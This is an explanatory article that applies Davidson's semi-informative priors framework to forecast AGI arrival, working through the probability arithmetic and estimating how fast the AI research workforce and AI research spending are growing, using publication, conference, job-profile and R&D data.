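# Forecasting AGI from the growth of the AI research workforce, 2026 to 2040

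## What the forecast counts and how failures become a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. Most attempts to forecast its arrival start from what the best AI systems can do, how quickly they improve, and how much computing power further progress might take. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) instead asked what someone who knows almost nothing about AI should believe about when AGI will arrive. This hypothetical person has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, and has learned each year only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has yet built AGI.

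Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and meant its forecast as a starting point for further adjustment. It leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, any estimate of how far the field has progressed toward AGI, comparisons between software and the brain, and the opinions of AI researchers. It does use some general knowledge, for instance that scientific fields often reach ambitious goals and that most experts consider AGI possible in principle. The more a reader trusts the excluded evidence, the less weight they should give this kind of forecast. Its probabilities are degrees of belief a person could reasonably hold with very little information.

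### AGI, effort and trials

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. One program may do all the tasks, or a collection of narrower programs may cover them together. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not run a company would not qualify, nor would one that could do both but cost ten times a human's salary.

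The forecast depends on whether research has already produced AGI, which in turn depends on how demanding the definition is. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a hard test that puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. But learning unfamiliar puzzles quickly is only part of what Davidson's definition requires, and the test does not compare the cost of the work with a human wage.

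Australian specialists disputed the announcement in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), and George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has slipped. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, discusses a scale that shows how much definitions can differ, running from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" AGI up to systems that outdo all humans. The paper behind the scale placed AI at "emerging" in its 2025 update. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Both judgements predate Astra, so they cannot settle whether Astra is AGI. But Davidson's "as well as any human" sits near the top of the scale, and forecasters in late 2026 still expect AGI in that sense to come later. The forecast therefore counts every year through 2026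 as a failure. It is of no use to anyone who thinks Huang was right by Davidson's definition, because the series of failures would already have ended.

The basic unit of effort is the researcher-year, one person's AI research work for one year. Unless stated otherwise, it excludes work done by AI systems. Cumulative effort is the total number of researcher-years from the start of the field to a given date, and a doubling means a doubling of that total, not of the workforce. Suppose a field has built up 100,000 researcher-years and now employs 10,000 people. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes ten years if the headcount stays flat, or five if it immediately rises to 20,000 and stays there.

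The method converts effort into a probability by dividing it into trials. A trial is a fixed unit of effort that the forecast treats as one chance of producing AGI. A prior is a probability that someone holds before seeing particular evidence. In a calendar-year prior, each year of research is one trial, however many people took part. In an effort-based prior, each increase of a fixed percentage in cumulative effort is one trial. The arithmetic is the same for both, but it is easier to learn with years.

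### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same each day and that, before any observations, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each sunrise then makes higher values more likely, and after *N* sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise if the observer had also seen two earlier days, one with a sunrise and one without.

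Under Laplace's rule, the chance that AGI arrives in the next trial after *n* failed trials is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counts 64 failed years from 1956 to the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80%. AGI therefore has about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 under this rule.

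Davidson rejects that figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 with no failures on record, gives the first year of research a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, and people knew that in 1956. The rule's results also depend on the length of a trial, which ought not to matter. With two-year trials the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%.

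Decades of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but they don't correct the mistake, because the calculation still includes no other reason for doubt. Problems of this kind usually take a long time, and that was a reason for doubt from the beginning. Including it lowers the forecast for 2036 as well as the one for 1957.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's remedy keeps Laplace's reasoning and makes its hidden choices adjustable. Besides the definition of a trial, there are three of them.

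The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, while Davidson's central value is 1/300 when each trial is a calendar year.

The number of virtual successes determines how fast failures lower the estimate. Virtual successes are named after the imaginary observations in Laplace's rule, and the first-trial probability is the share of those observations that are successes. One virtual success and 299 virtual failures make 1/300. Three virtual successes and 897 virtual failures also make 1/300, but real failures then lower the estimate more slowly. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. With one virtual success, the probability for the next trial drops to 1/200. With ten it drops only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one it drops to 1/1100. Davidson finds the last two changes unreasonable. A hundred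 failures at odds of 1/100 are somewhat surprising and should teach an observer something, but not that the task is eleven times harder than it looked. He favours values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

The start date is the year from which trials count. Davidson uses 1956, arguing that the absence of AGI before anyone seriously tried to build it is weak evidence about how hard it is.

With one virtual success, the whole calculation fits into one line. Let *b* be 1 divided by the first-trial probability, minus 1, which is the number of virtual failures. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). Multiplying such fractions for *m* trials in a row cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, just as it did with Laplace's rule, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

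chance of success in the next *m* trials = *m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*).

Laplace's rule is the case *b* = 1. Before any failures (*n* = 0), the chance of success within the first *b* trials is exactly one half. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives *b* = 299, which means an even chance of AGI within 299 years of the start.

For the calendar-year prior, *b* is 299, *n* is 64 at the end of 2020, and *m* is 16. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

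The failures are only a small part of why this figure is low. If the yearly chance had stayed at 1/300, with no learning from the record, the probability over 16 years would have been 5.2%, so 64 years without AGI lower the forecast by only one percentage point. On these inputs, there is little support for the common argument that a field which has failed for so long is unlikely to succeed soon. To get a much smaller number, a forecaster would have to have expected, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

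For a fixed end year, each further failure moves one trial from *m* to *n*, so the denominator stays at 379 and the numerator falls by one. At the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years left, the chance by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a short guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, counts 65 failures because it starts from the end of 2021. The guide also mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036. The first-trial probability is a third of one percent.

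So the result depends mainly on 1/300, and the support for 1/300 is thin. Davidson drew on four comparisons:

- Technologies that serious scientific fields set out to develop. Eleven successful cases took a median of 75 years. A list of successes flatters the odds, so Davidson marked them down to a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300.
- Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance, the world should expect an implausible number of transformative inventions every decade. This suggests a ceiling of about 1/100.
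- Past developments that transformed work and society. Assuming that history holds two of them, the ceiling is about 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of roughly 1 in 170 a year. Davidson considers this the best data and the least relevant comparison.

The report calls all four arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 as reasonable.

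A more basic objection is that research does not resemble a series of independent draws, because work accumulates and nobody could have built AGI in 1957 by luck. Davidson agrees that the model is not literally true, and tried a variant in which AGI requires several separate achievements. When both versions give the same chance of AGI over the first hundred years, the variant puts less of that chance in the early decades and more in the later ones, and its probability for 2036 is between one and two times as high. The gap is small because the variant makes no assumption about how many of the achievements are still missing. A forecaster who knew that several were missing could arrive at a much lower probability, but the exercise excludes that kind of evidence.

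### Counting effort in percentages

A calendar-year prior treats 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same as 2026. Davidson instead makes each 1% increase in cumulative effort a trial. Davidson also considered making each researcher-year a trial, but found that this implies far more certainty about the size of the task than anyone has. Almost all the probability of AGI would fall within one or two factors of ten in total effort, and in an exponentially growing field, within about 20 years. Davidson justifies the 1% trials with two assumptions.

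The first comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the speed of technical progress depends on the number of researchers and on the level that technology has already reached:

speed of progress = δ × *L* × *A*^φ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects current research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, they make new ideas harder to find. Jones argued that φ must be less than 1, because if it were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double technology's percentage growth rate. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers rose exponentially while that growth rate stayed roughly constant.

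The second assumption is that each 1% rise in the level of AI technology has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI. Under Jones's model, this means each 1% rise in cumulative effort also has a constant chance of yielding AGI. If φ were 0.5, for example, 1% more effort would raise the level of technology by about 2%, regardless of the field's size or age.

Measurements support the first assumption, although they cover research in general rather than AI specifically. The second assumption rests on judgement. Davidson concedes that one could instead assign equal chances to equal absolute steps in technology, but prefers percentages partly because of an impression that major breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each further percent of progress. If breakthroughs do become more frequent, counting by percentages makes the later chances too low.

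Under this rule, every doubling of cumulative effort contains about 70 trials, each a 1% increase, whether the total goes from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 or from one million to two million. The 1% step is chosen for convenience. Smaller steps would give more trials with a lower chance of success each, and the forecast would hardly change. The first researcher-year would be an infinite percentage increase from zero, so Davidson assumes that a little AI research had already taken place before 1956 and that the field was growing steadily by then.

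If a field's workforce grows at a constant rate, its cumulative effort grows at the same rate in the long run, and each year brings the same number of trials. A prior based on calendar years then behaves like one based on effort, and Davidson sets the chance per trial so that the two agree exactly when the field grows at an ordinary pace. Faster growth means more trials each year and a higher chance of reaching AGI by a given date.

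## Measuring how fast the number of AI researchers is growing

The estimated probability of AGI depends on how fast the field is growing, but nobody counts AI researchers directly. The sources Davidson reviewed implied growth of 3% to 21% a year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 3% growth gave a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036, and 21% growth gave an 11% chance.

The available substitutes for a direct count of researchers are papers, paper authors, conference submissions, conference attendance and online job profiles. All of them misstate the number of researchers, but they still give the correct growth rate if the number is off by the same factor every year. For example, a database that lists every researcher twice doubles the headcount without changing the growth rate. Errors that change over time can distort the growth rate, for instance when a larger share of researchers joins a website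 each year, or when writing a paper takes less work than it used to.

### The evidence behind Davidson's 11%

Davidson preferred the 2019 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of statistics, which showed the number of peer-reviewed AI papers growing by 11.4% a year over 20 years. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. OECD figures showed AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten years of that period. In an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord put the growth in researchers at between 3% and 12%.

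Two other figures are headcounts. One source found 22,400 published AI researchers in 2019, 19% more than in 2018. The Chinese technology company Tencent estimated in 2017 that there were 200,000 AI researchers. Davidson converted both totals into long-run growth rates by assuming that ten people worked on AI in 1956, which gives 13% and 17% a year. The totals differ by a factor of nine, but over six decades that changes the yearly rate by only four percentage points. Such an average is therefore hard to get badly wrong, but it is of little use for estimating how fast the field is growing now.

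Davidson chose 11%, near the middle of the range. The sources differed most for the 2010s, when conference attendance grew about seven times as fast as the OECD's count of publications. The newer data differ in a similar way, but they are detailed enough to explain some of the difference.

### Papers and their authors

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the closest successor to Davidson's preferred figure. It uses software to identify AI publications among the English-language works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The number of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8% a year, and grew by 6.3% in 2024 alone. The AI Index has used OpenAlex only since 2025, so some of the drop from 11.4% may come from the change of database.

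Paper counts may exaggerate the growth of the workforce if each researcher now writes more papers, especially with AI's help. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checked this for computer science as a whole. It identified individual authors on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without formal publication, and divided each paper equally among its authors, so that five co-authors get a fifth of a paper each. The number of papers then equals the number of authors times the average total credited to each author, so growth in papers splits exactly into growth in the number of authors and growth in output per author.

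Growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025, when AI writing tools were spreading quickly. Over a longer period, paper counts understate the growth in authors. The average author's name appeared on 53% more papers a year in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2012, but the number of authors per paper rose by 80%. If each paper is divided equally among its authors, the average author's output fell by 15%. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found a similar rise in authors per computer science paper, from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024.

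In the two large collections that Li and colleagues examined, the number of authors grew 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster than the number of papers. If the same holds for AI, the Stanford figure of 8.8% annual growth in papers means roughly 10.5% annual growth in authors.

A direct count of authors gives a much higher rate. The arXiv data contain 155,620 active computer science authors in 2021 and 308,583 in 2025, an increase of 18.7% a year. But part of this increase comes from established researchers who started posting to arXiv. About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published something elsewhere. In DBLP, a bibliography of formally published computer science, the number of authors grew by 6.9% a year between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, compared with 23% a year on arXiv. Over roughly the same years, the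 share of DBLP's authors with a paper on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points.

The amount to subtract from the recent 18.7% is a matter of judgement. Before 2023, the number of authors on arXiv grew about 15% a year faster than the number in DBLP. If the gap has been half as large since 2021, which is a guess, the underlying growth in computer science authors is between 10% and 11%. Counts of formal publications may also have missed real growth, because some researchers now post their work on arXiv and never submit it to a journal.

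AI has grown faster than computer science as a whole. Across the eight arXiv categories that Li and colleagues class as AI, which include machine learning, computer vision and robotics, the number of authors grew by about 34% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, compared with 23% for all of computer science. Some of this difference may come from arXiv's particular popularity with machine-learning researchers. If the whole difference were real and also applied to formal publications, DBLP's 6.9% growth rate would become about 17% for AI.

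*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), by contrast, found that the number of authors in five AI subfields rose quickly from 2015 and peaked in 2023. The drop after 2023 is more likely to reflect a delay in the records than a shrinking workforce, because the study uses OpenAlex, and Li and colleagues found that catalogues of this kind take time to add recent work. On arXiv, which records a paper as soon as it appears, the number of authors was still rising in 2025.

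### Conference submissions

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, and submission counts are available within weeks. Among the leading conferences, NeurIPS 2025 received 21,575 submissions to its main track, ICLR 2026 received 19,525, and ICML 2026 received 24,661.

ICML received 5,513 submissions in 2021 and 12,107 in 2025, according to figures and an official email posted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!* That is growth of 22% a year. In 2026 the number doubled. The 2025 total leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review, so the true increase in 2026 was probably a little smaller, but no plausible growth in the workforce could explain most of it.

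Growth at a single conference also combines the field's growth with the conference's own rise in popularity. Li and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR grew 23.9-fold from 2017 to 2025 and the number of people submitting grew 25-fold, or about 50% a year. But ICLR was small in 2017, when it accepted 198 papers according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Many of the later authors would have sent their work elsewhere that year. Adding several conferences together does not solve the problem, because authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next one.

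Since 2025, the number of submissions has become a much worse measure of the number of researchers. In explaining its rules for 2027, ICLR wrote that AI systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot verify the claims in them. About 20% of the papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 had no author on the list of reviewers. The organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. About 40% of the papers with no reviewer as an author came from people who had submitted several such papers. At other conferences, much of the latest growth has come from papers with no author qualified to review.

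ICLR stresses that most of the earlier growth came before AI tools could do much of the work, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found up to 2025. So the growth of 22% a year at ICML from 2021 to 2025 probably reflects a real increase in researchers, although it describes only one popular conference. Workforce forecasts should exclude the doubling in 2026. The next few years won't be comparable either, because ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers and allows newcomers only one paper without an experienced co-author.

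### Conference attendance

Attendance at the 16 conferences that Stanford HAI tracks totaled 101,120 in 2025. Someone who went to three of them counts three times, and the total includes people who watched online. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) warns that the move to online and mixed formats makes years harder to compare.

NeurIPS attendance shows how much the choice of starting year can affect the estimated growth rate. The conference had 13,000 attendees in 2019, 22,823 in 2020, when it was entirely online, 15,390 in 2022 and about 26,400 in 2025. Attendance grew by 3% a year from 2020 to 2025, 20% a year from 2022 to 2025 and 12.5% a year from 2019 to 2025. The comparison with 2019 is the fairest, because most people attended in person in both years.

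The growth rate at ICML depends just as much on the end year. Attendance rose from 6,483 in 2019 to a little over 8,000 in 2025, which is less than 4% a year. Then 22,789 people registered for 2026, which raises the average since 2019 to 20% a year. The conference had moved from Vancouver to Seoul, which is easier for researchers in East Asia to reach, and in-person places sold out for the first time. Attendance depends on the location, the size of the venue and how much the subject interests people who don't do research in it. A jump in one year is therefore not a useful measure of growth in the number of researchers, though an average over several years at several conferences might be.

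### Job profiles

Companies such as Revelio Labs collect public professional profiles, which cover people who never publish. The think tank Interface used these profiles to track more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) sorts them into three tiers: people with some knowledge of AI, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. Only the third tier comes close to the people a count of researcher-years should include. In Germany it has just over 17,000 people, compared with more than 75,000 software and data professionals and nearly 25,000 people with some knowledge of AI. Researchers and engineers make up about one in seven of the total in both Germany and San Francisco. If that share held everywhere, the 1.6 million would include around 230,000 AI researchers and engineers. The data leave out workers in China, so the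 world total is higher.

A second collection, from the firm Zeki, identifies people by what they have produced, such as papers, datasets and AI models. Stanford HAI reports that Zeki's figures for 2025 include 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The German figure is nearly three times Interface's number of researchers and engineers. The total for the 21 countries listed, which again do not include China, is about 523,000.

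These collections are better at showing where people work than how quickly their number is growing. Interface reports that the European Union's AI workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023, which is about 10% a year. Most of that workforce presumably did software and data work, and people can change their profiles without changing their work. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of LinkedIn members who added AI skills to their profiles grew 80-fold between 2016 and 2025. Relabelling on this scale would raise the measured growth rate.

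A fall in migration to one country does not necessarily mean that there are fewer AI researchers worldwide. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, but someone who stays in Bengaluru or Toronto and continues the same research adds just as much to the world total.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

All these measures cover anyone who publishes on AI or works with it, but much of this work has little to do with AGI, the subject of Davidson's question. In 2024, more than 26,000 people who had previously published only outside computer science posted their first computer science paper on arXiv, three quarters of them from the life sciences, medicine or engineering. Counts of AI authors include a radiologist who publishes a program for reading chest scans but omit an engineer who trains OpenAI's next model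 and never publishes.

Universities publish most AI papers, but companies build most of the leading models. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, companies made 87 on their own and universities made one. Companies also produced fewer of the 100 most-cited AI publications, falling from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. If this is because companies now keep more of their work secret, publication data increasingly miss the researchers who matter most for forecasting AGI.

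A narrower count could include only research staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their Chinese competitors. Calculating a growth rate would require at least two such counts, taken several years apart and using the same definition. Total staff numbers are a poor substitute, because a company that starts selling its models also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and their numbers can grow much faster than the research team. The group has certainly grown quickly since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, because both companies began with no staff. But many of their researchers had already worked on AI elsewhere, and someone who moves from Google to Anthropic doesn't add to the total researcher-years spent on AI.

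The choice of which researchers to count can affect the measured growth rate more than any error in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people work towards general systems and their number grows by 40% a year, while the number of other AI researchers, 195,000, grows by 8%. A forecaster who counts everyone would use a growth rate of 8.8%, while one who thinks only the 5,000 matter would use 40%.

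A broad count includes work outside the leading laboratories, which has often been useful to them, and it does not require a forecaster to know in advance which research will lead to AGI. But papers that apply existing methods to crop yields or X-rays probably bring AGI no closer, and a broad count gives them the same weight as work on new methods.

The broad count is more consistent for this forecast. Davidson compares AI with a typical growth rate of 4.3%, which is the growth of all American research and development from 1930 to 2014, including its slow and routine parts. Many fields contain a small group that is growing much faster than the rest, so comparing only AI's fastest-growing group with all of American research would make AI look more unusual than it is. A narrow count would also need its own start date, because researchers who began in 2015 can be treated as continuing a field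 that began in 1956 only if their predecessors are counted too.

### Are the new researchers less productive?

Davidson wanted a growth rate adjusted for researcher quality but had no data for one. The objection to an unadjusted rate is that a field growing this quickly must fill up with beginners, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the amount of research.

The arXiv data support the premise. Two thirds of the computer science authors active in 2025 had joined since 2021. If credit for each paper is split among its authors, these newcomers produced an average of a third of a paper each in 2025, while authors active in both 2021 and 2025 produced almost one. More than half of the authors active in 2021 posted no computer science paper in 2025, which means many people stay in the field only briefly.

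But less productive newcomers need not change average output, because the field already had plenty of them. People who published in 2021 but not in 2025 had also produced about a third of a paper each. Output per author fell by just 1% between those two years. Weighting every author by output lowers the growth rate from 18.7% to 18.4%.

This result depends on the authors who stayed, whose output rose by 41%. Some of that increase probably came from experience, and some may have come from AI help, which a count of human effort should leave out. Under the strict assumption that none of the increase was real, output would have grown by about 14% a year. That would be roughly a quarter less than the measured growth, which is a substantial reduction, but the field would still be growing faster than an ordinary one.

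Paper counts are also a poor measure of quality. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. In a field that grows at a steady rate, the number of experienced people should grow as fast as the number of beginners, with a lag of a few years. A widening gap means that growth has recently sped up, fewer beginners are becoming experts, or each person is submitting more. ICML's figures cannot separate these explanations.

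More authors also now have only a small share of a paper. Among people in their first year on arXiv, the proportion credited with less than a quarter of a paper rose from 47% in 2021 to 57% in 2025. It also rose among people with longer records. Nearly everyone with less than a quarter of a paper had written just one, with at least four co-authors. An author may therefore represent less of a researcher-year than before. If the average contribution falls by 2% a year, 11% growth in the number of people becomes about 9% growth in effective effort.

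### Which growth rate the evidence supports

| Measure | Source | Latest level | Growth per year | Likely error as a measure of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | Stanford HAI | 258,000 (2024) | 8.8% (2013–2024); 6.3% in 2024 | Too low, because teams are getting larger |
| Authors of formally published computer science | Li and colleagues | – | 6.9% (2010–2012 to 2021–2023) | Too low, because AI grows faster than the rest |
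| Computer science authors on arXiv | Li and colleagues | 308,583 (2025) | 18.7% (2021–2025) | Too high from wider use of arXiv; too low from including other subjects |
| AI authors on arXiv | Li and colleagues | – | 34% (2010–2012 to 2023–2025) | Too high, because more researchers use arXiv |
| Submissions to ICML | *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!* and ICML | 24,661 (2026) | 22% (2021–2025); doubled in 2026 | Too high, above all in 2026 |
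| Attendance at NeurIPS | NeurIPS | 26,400 (2025) | 12.5% (2019–2025) | Unclear; includes people who do no research |
| Attendance at ICML | ICML | 22,789 (2026) | Under 4% (2019–2025); 20% (2019–2026) | Unclear; depends on place and format |
| AI workforce in the European Union | Interface | – | 10% (2016–2023) | Probably too high, from engineers and relabelled jobs |
| Research staff at leading laboratories | – | – | Not established | Total staff would include people who do no research |

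The worked examples use growth of 4.3% a year in the slow case, 11% in the middle case and 20% in the fast case. The middle case fits the recent data best. Estimates of annual growth are about 10.5% from publications corrected for team size, 10% from the European workforce and 12.5% from attendance at NeurIPS. Their agreement is more convincing because they have different faults, although the correction for team size is rough and the workforce figure covers only Europe. Davidson's 11% therefore still fits the data, but partly by luck, since the paper counts it was based on now show slower growth.

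The fast case is a reasonable upper estimate for people publishing on AI. It is close to the raw growth in arXiv authors, and it would be about right if AI's lead over the rest of computer science is as large as it appears on arXiv. The slow case lies below almost every measure in the table, so it has little support as a description of the present. It is useful for showing what happens if growth soon falls to the level of an ordinary research field.

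Some measured rates are well above 20%, but they don't justify a fourth case. The 34% rate for AI authors partly reflects more than a decade of researchers taking up arXiv, and the recent jump in submissions includes papers that took very little human work. Research staff at the leading laboratories may really be growing faster than 20% a year. But a forecast based on them alone would need a different start date and typical growth rate, so using their growth in this calculation would make the probability misleadingly high.

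## Measuring how fast AI research spending is growing

Research budgets partly correct two faults of a headcount, because they include people who never publish and give more weight to higher-paid people. They also include the computers used for experiments, which is both the main advantage of measuring spending and the main difficulty.

Another reason to consider spending is that Davidson's typical growth rate of 4.3% comes from spending data. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) calculated it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research productivity in the American economy. If growth in an ordinary field is measured in dollars, perhaps growth in AI research should be too.

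### From dollars to effective researchers

Bloom and his co-authors divided each year's research spending by the average pay of highly skilled workers that year, rather than using the growth of spending directly. They called the result the effective number of researchers, and it had risen 23-fold since the 1930s.

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each and, four years later, 150 at $400,000 each. Its pay bill has tripled from $20 million to $60 million, or 32% growth a year, while the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year. Dividing each bill by that year's pay per researcher removes the effect of rising pay and gives the headcounts of 100 and 150.

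Over long periods, adjusting for inflation greatly reduces the measured growth in research spending. According to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a series on American research funding, total US spending on research and development (R&D) rose by nearly 16,000% in 70 years, but by only about 1,670% after adjustment for inflation. Skilled workers' pay has risen faster than prices, so adjusting for pay instead would lower the growth further.

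The result depends on whose pay the forecaster uses. Bloom and his co-authors used pay across the whole economy. If economy-wide pay had risen only from $200,000 to $230,000 in the example, the laboratory's second pay bill would be equivalent to 261 effective researchers instead of 150, and their number would have grown by 27% a year. That higher figure is right if the laboratory doubled its pay to attract much better people, but too high if rival laboratories were bidding for the same people, because the extra money then bought no extra research.

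Large pay gaps make it hard to infer the amount of AI research labor from spending on salaries. Epoch AI estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000 a year and that a few stars earn more than $30 million. If pay were proportional to research ability, one of those stars would equal more than 600 postdocs. Epoch AI calls it naive to attribute such gaps to some researchers being vastly superior. Someone who decides how to use a billion dollars' worth of computing may be worth a huge salary even if their decisions are only slightly better than the next candidate's.

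### Leaving out data centres and customers

Most of the AI spending in the news pays for data centres, which are used mostly for things other than AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, funded by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. OpenAI used only a small part of this computing power at the end of 2025, and used some of that to serve customers.

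Company accounts help to separate research spending from capital investment. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) explains in *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* that R&D expense excludes the purchase price of buildings and equipment but includes their depreciation, the part of the price that a company charges to each year of use. In 2023, American companies that did or funded R&D made $910 billion of capital investments, of which $38 billion went on assets for domestic research, so a forecaster who used total investment to measure research would mostly be counting other spending. Rented computers appear in expenses as the company pays for them, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned few of its own computers in 2024.

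The largest figure in Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 is also unsuitable for measuring growth in research spending. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These payments are spread over many future years and cover computing for customers as well as for research.

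### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI's research expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, an increase of 146%, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's accounts list the cost of revenue separately. It rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion and probably consists largely of computing for customers. The figures are fairly solid by industry standards. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) traces them to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron shared with the Financial Times.

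Epoch AI's figures give a lower growth rate of 80% for research computing alone, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The projection may have been too low, since OpenAI's accounts show $10.59 billion of research spending going to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. Epoch AI also estimates that only about a tenth of the 2024 total paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and other work. The often-quoted cost of training a famous model is therefore a poor guide to the size or growth of a research budget.

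For Anthropic, the filing gives a single figure for all computing. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. This 4.3-fold increase includes the cost of serving customers, whose numbers were also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on computing for customers in 2025, so research took about 60%. If that share fell to 40% in 2026, which is a guess, research computing would still have grown almost threefold.

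Some of that growth reflects higher prices for computing. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, about half of its computing expense for the quarter, and Rijo quotes the company saying that this costs "significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. Paying more for the same chips raises a laboratory's spending without buying more computing, just as paying more for the same researchers raises spending without adding staff. Dividing spending by researchers' pay does not correct for higher computing prices.

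### Official statistics

Government surveys cover far more companies, but their results come out years later. NCSES asks American businesses with at least ten employees how much of their domestic R&D concerns AI. Its tables, titled *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, show $20.6 billion in 2020, $28.9 billion in 2021 and $37.0 billion in 2022. For 2023, the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* gives $65 billion. Spending grew by an average of 47% a year from 2020 to 2023, with annual growth ranging from 28% in 2022 to 76% in 2023.

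Spending on AI research rose by $28 billion in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, while all business R&D rose by only about $30 billion. Companies probably moved money from other research into AI and also began to describe existing projects as AI. The comparison is slightly skewed because NCSES found that some companies had stopped reporting spending that did not meet its definition of R&D, which held down the 2023 total. But this change doesn't explain why AI spending rose so sharply.

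The earlier figures have weaknesses too. More than half of the 2022 estimate comes from filling in missing answers and giving other companies' answers more weight. Companies with 250 or more employees did 89% of AI research in 2021, according to NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*. A few of them could change the national total by classifying their projects differently.

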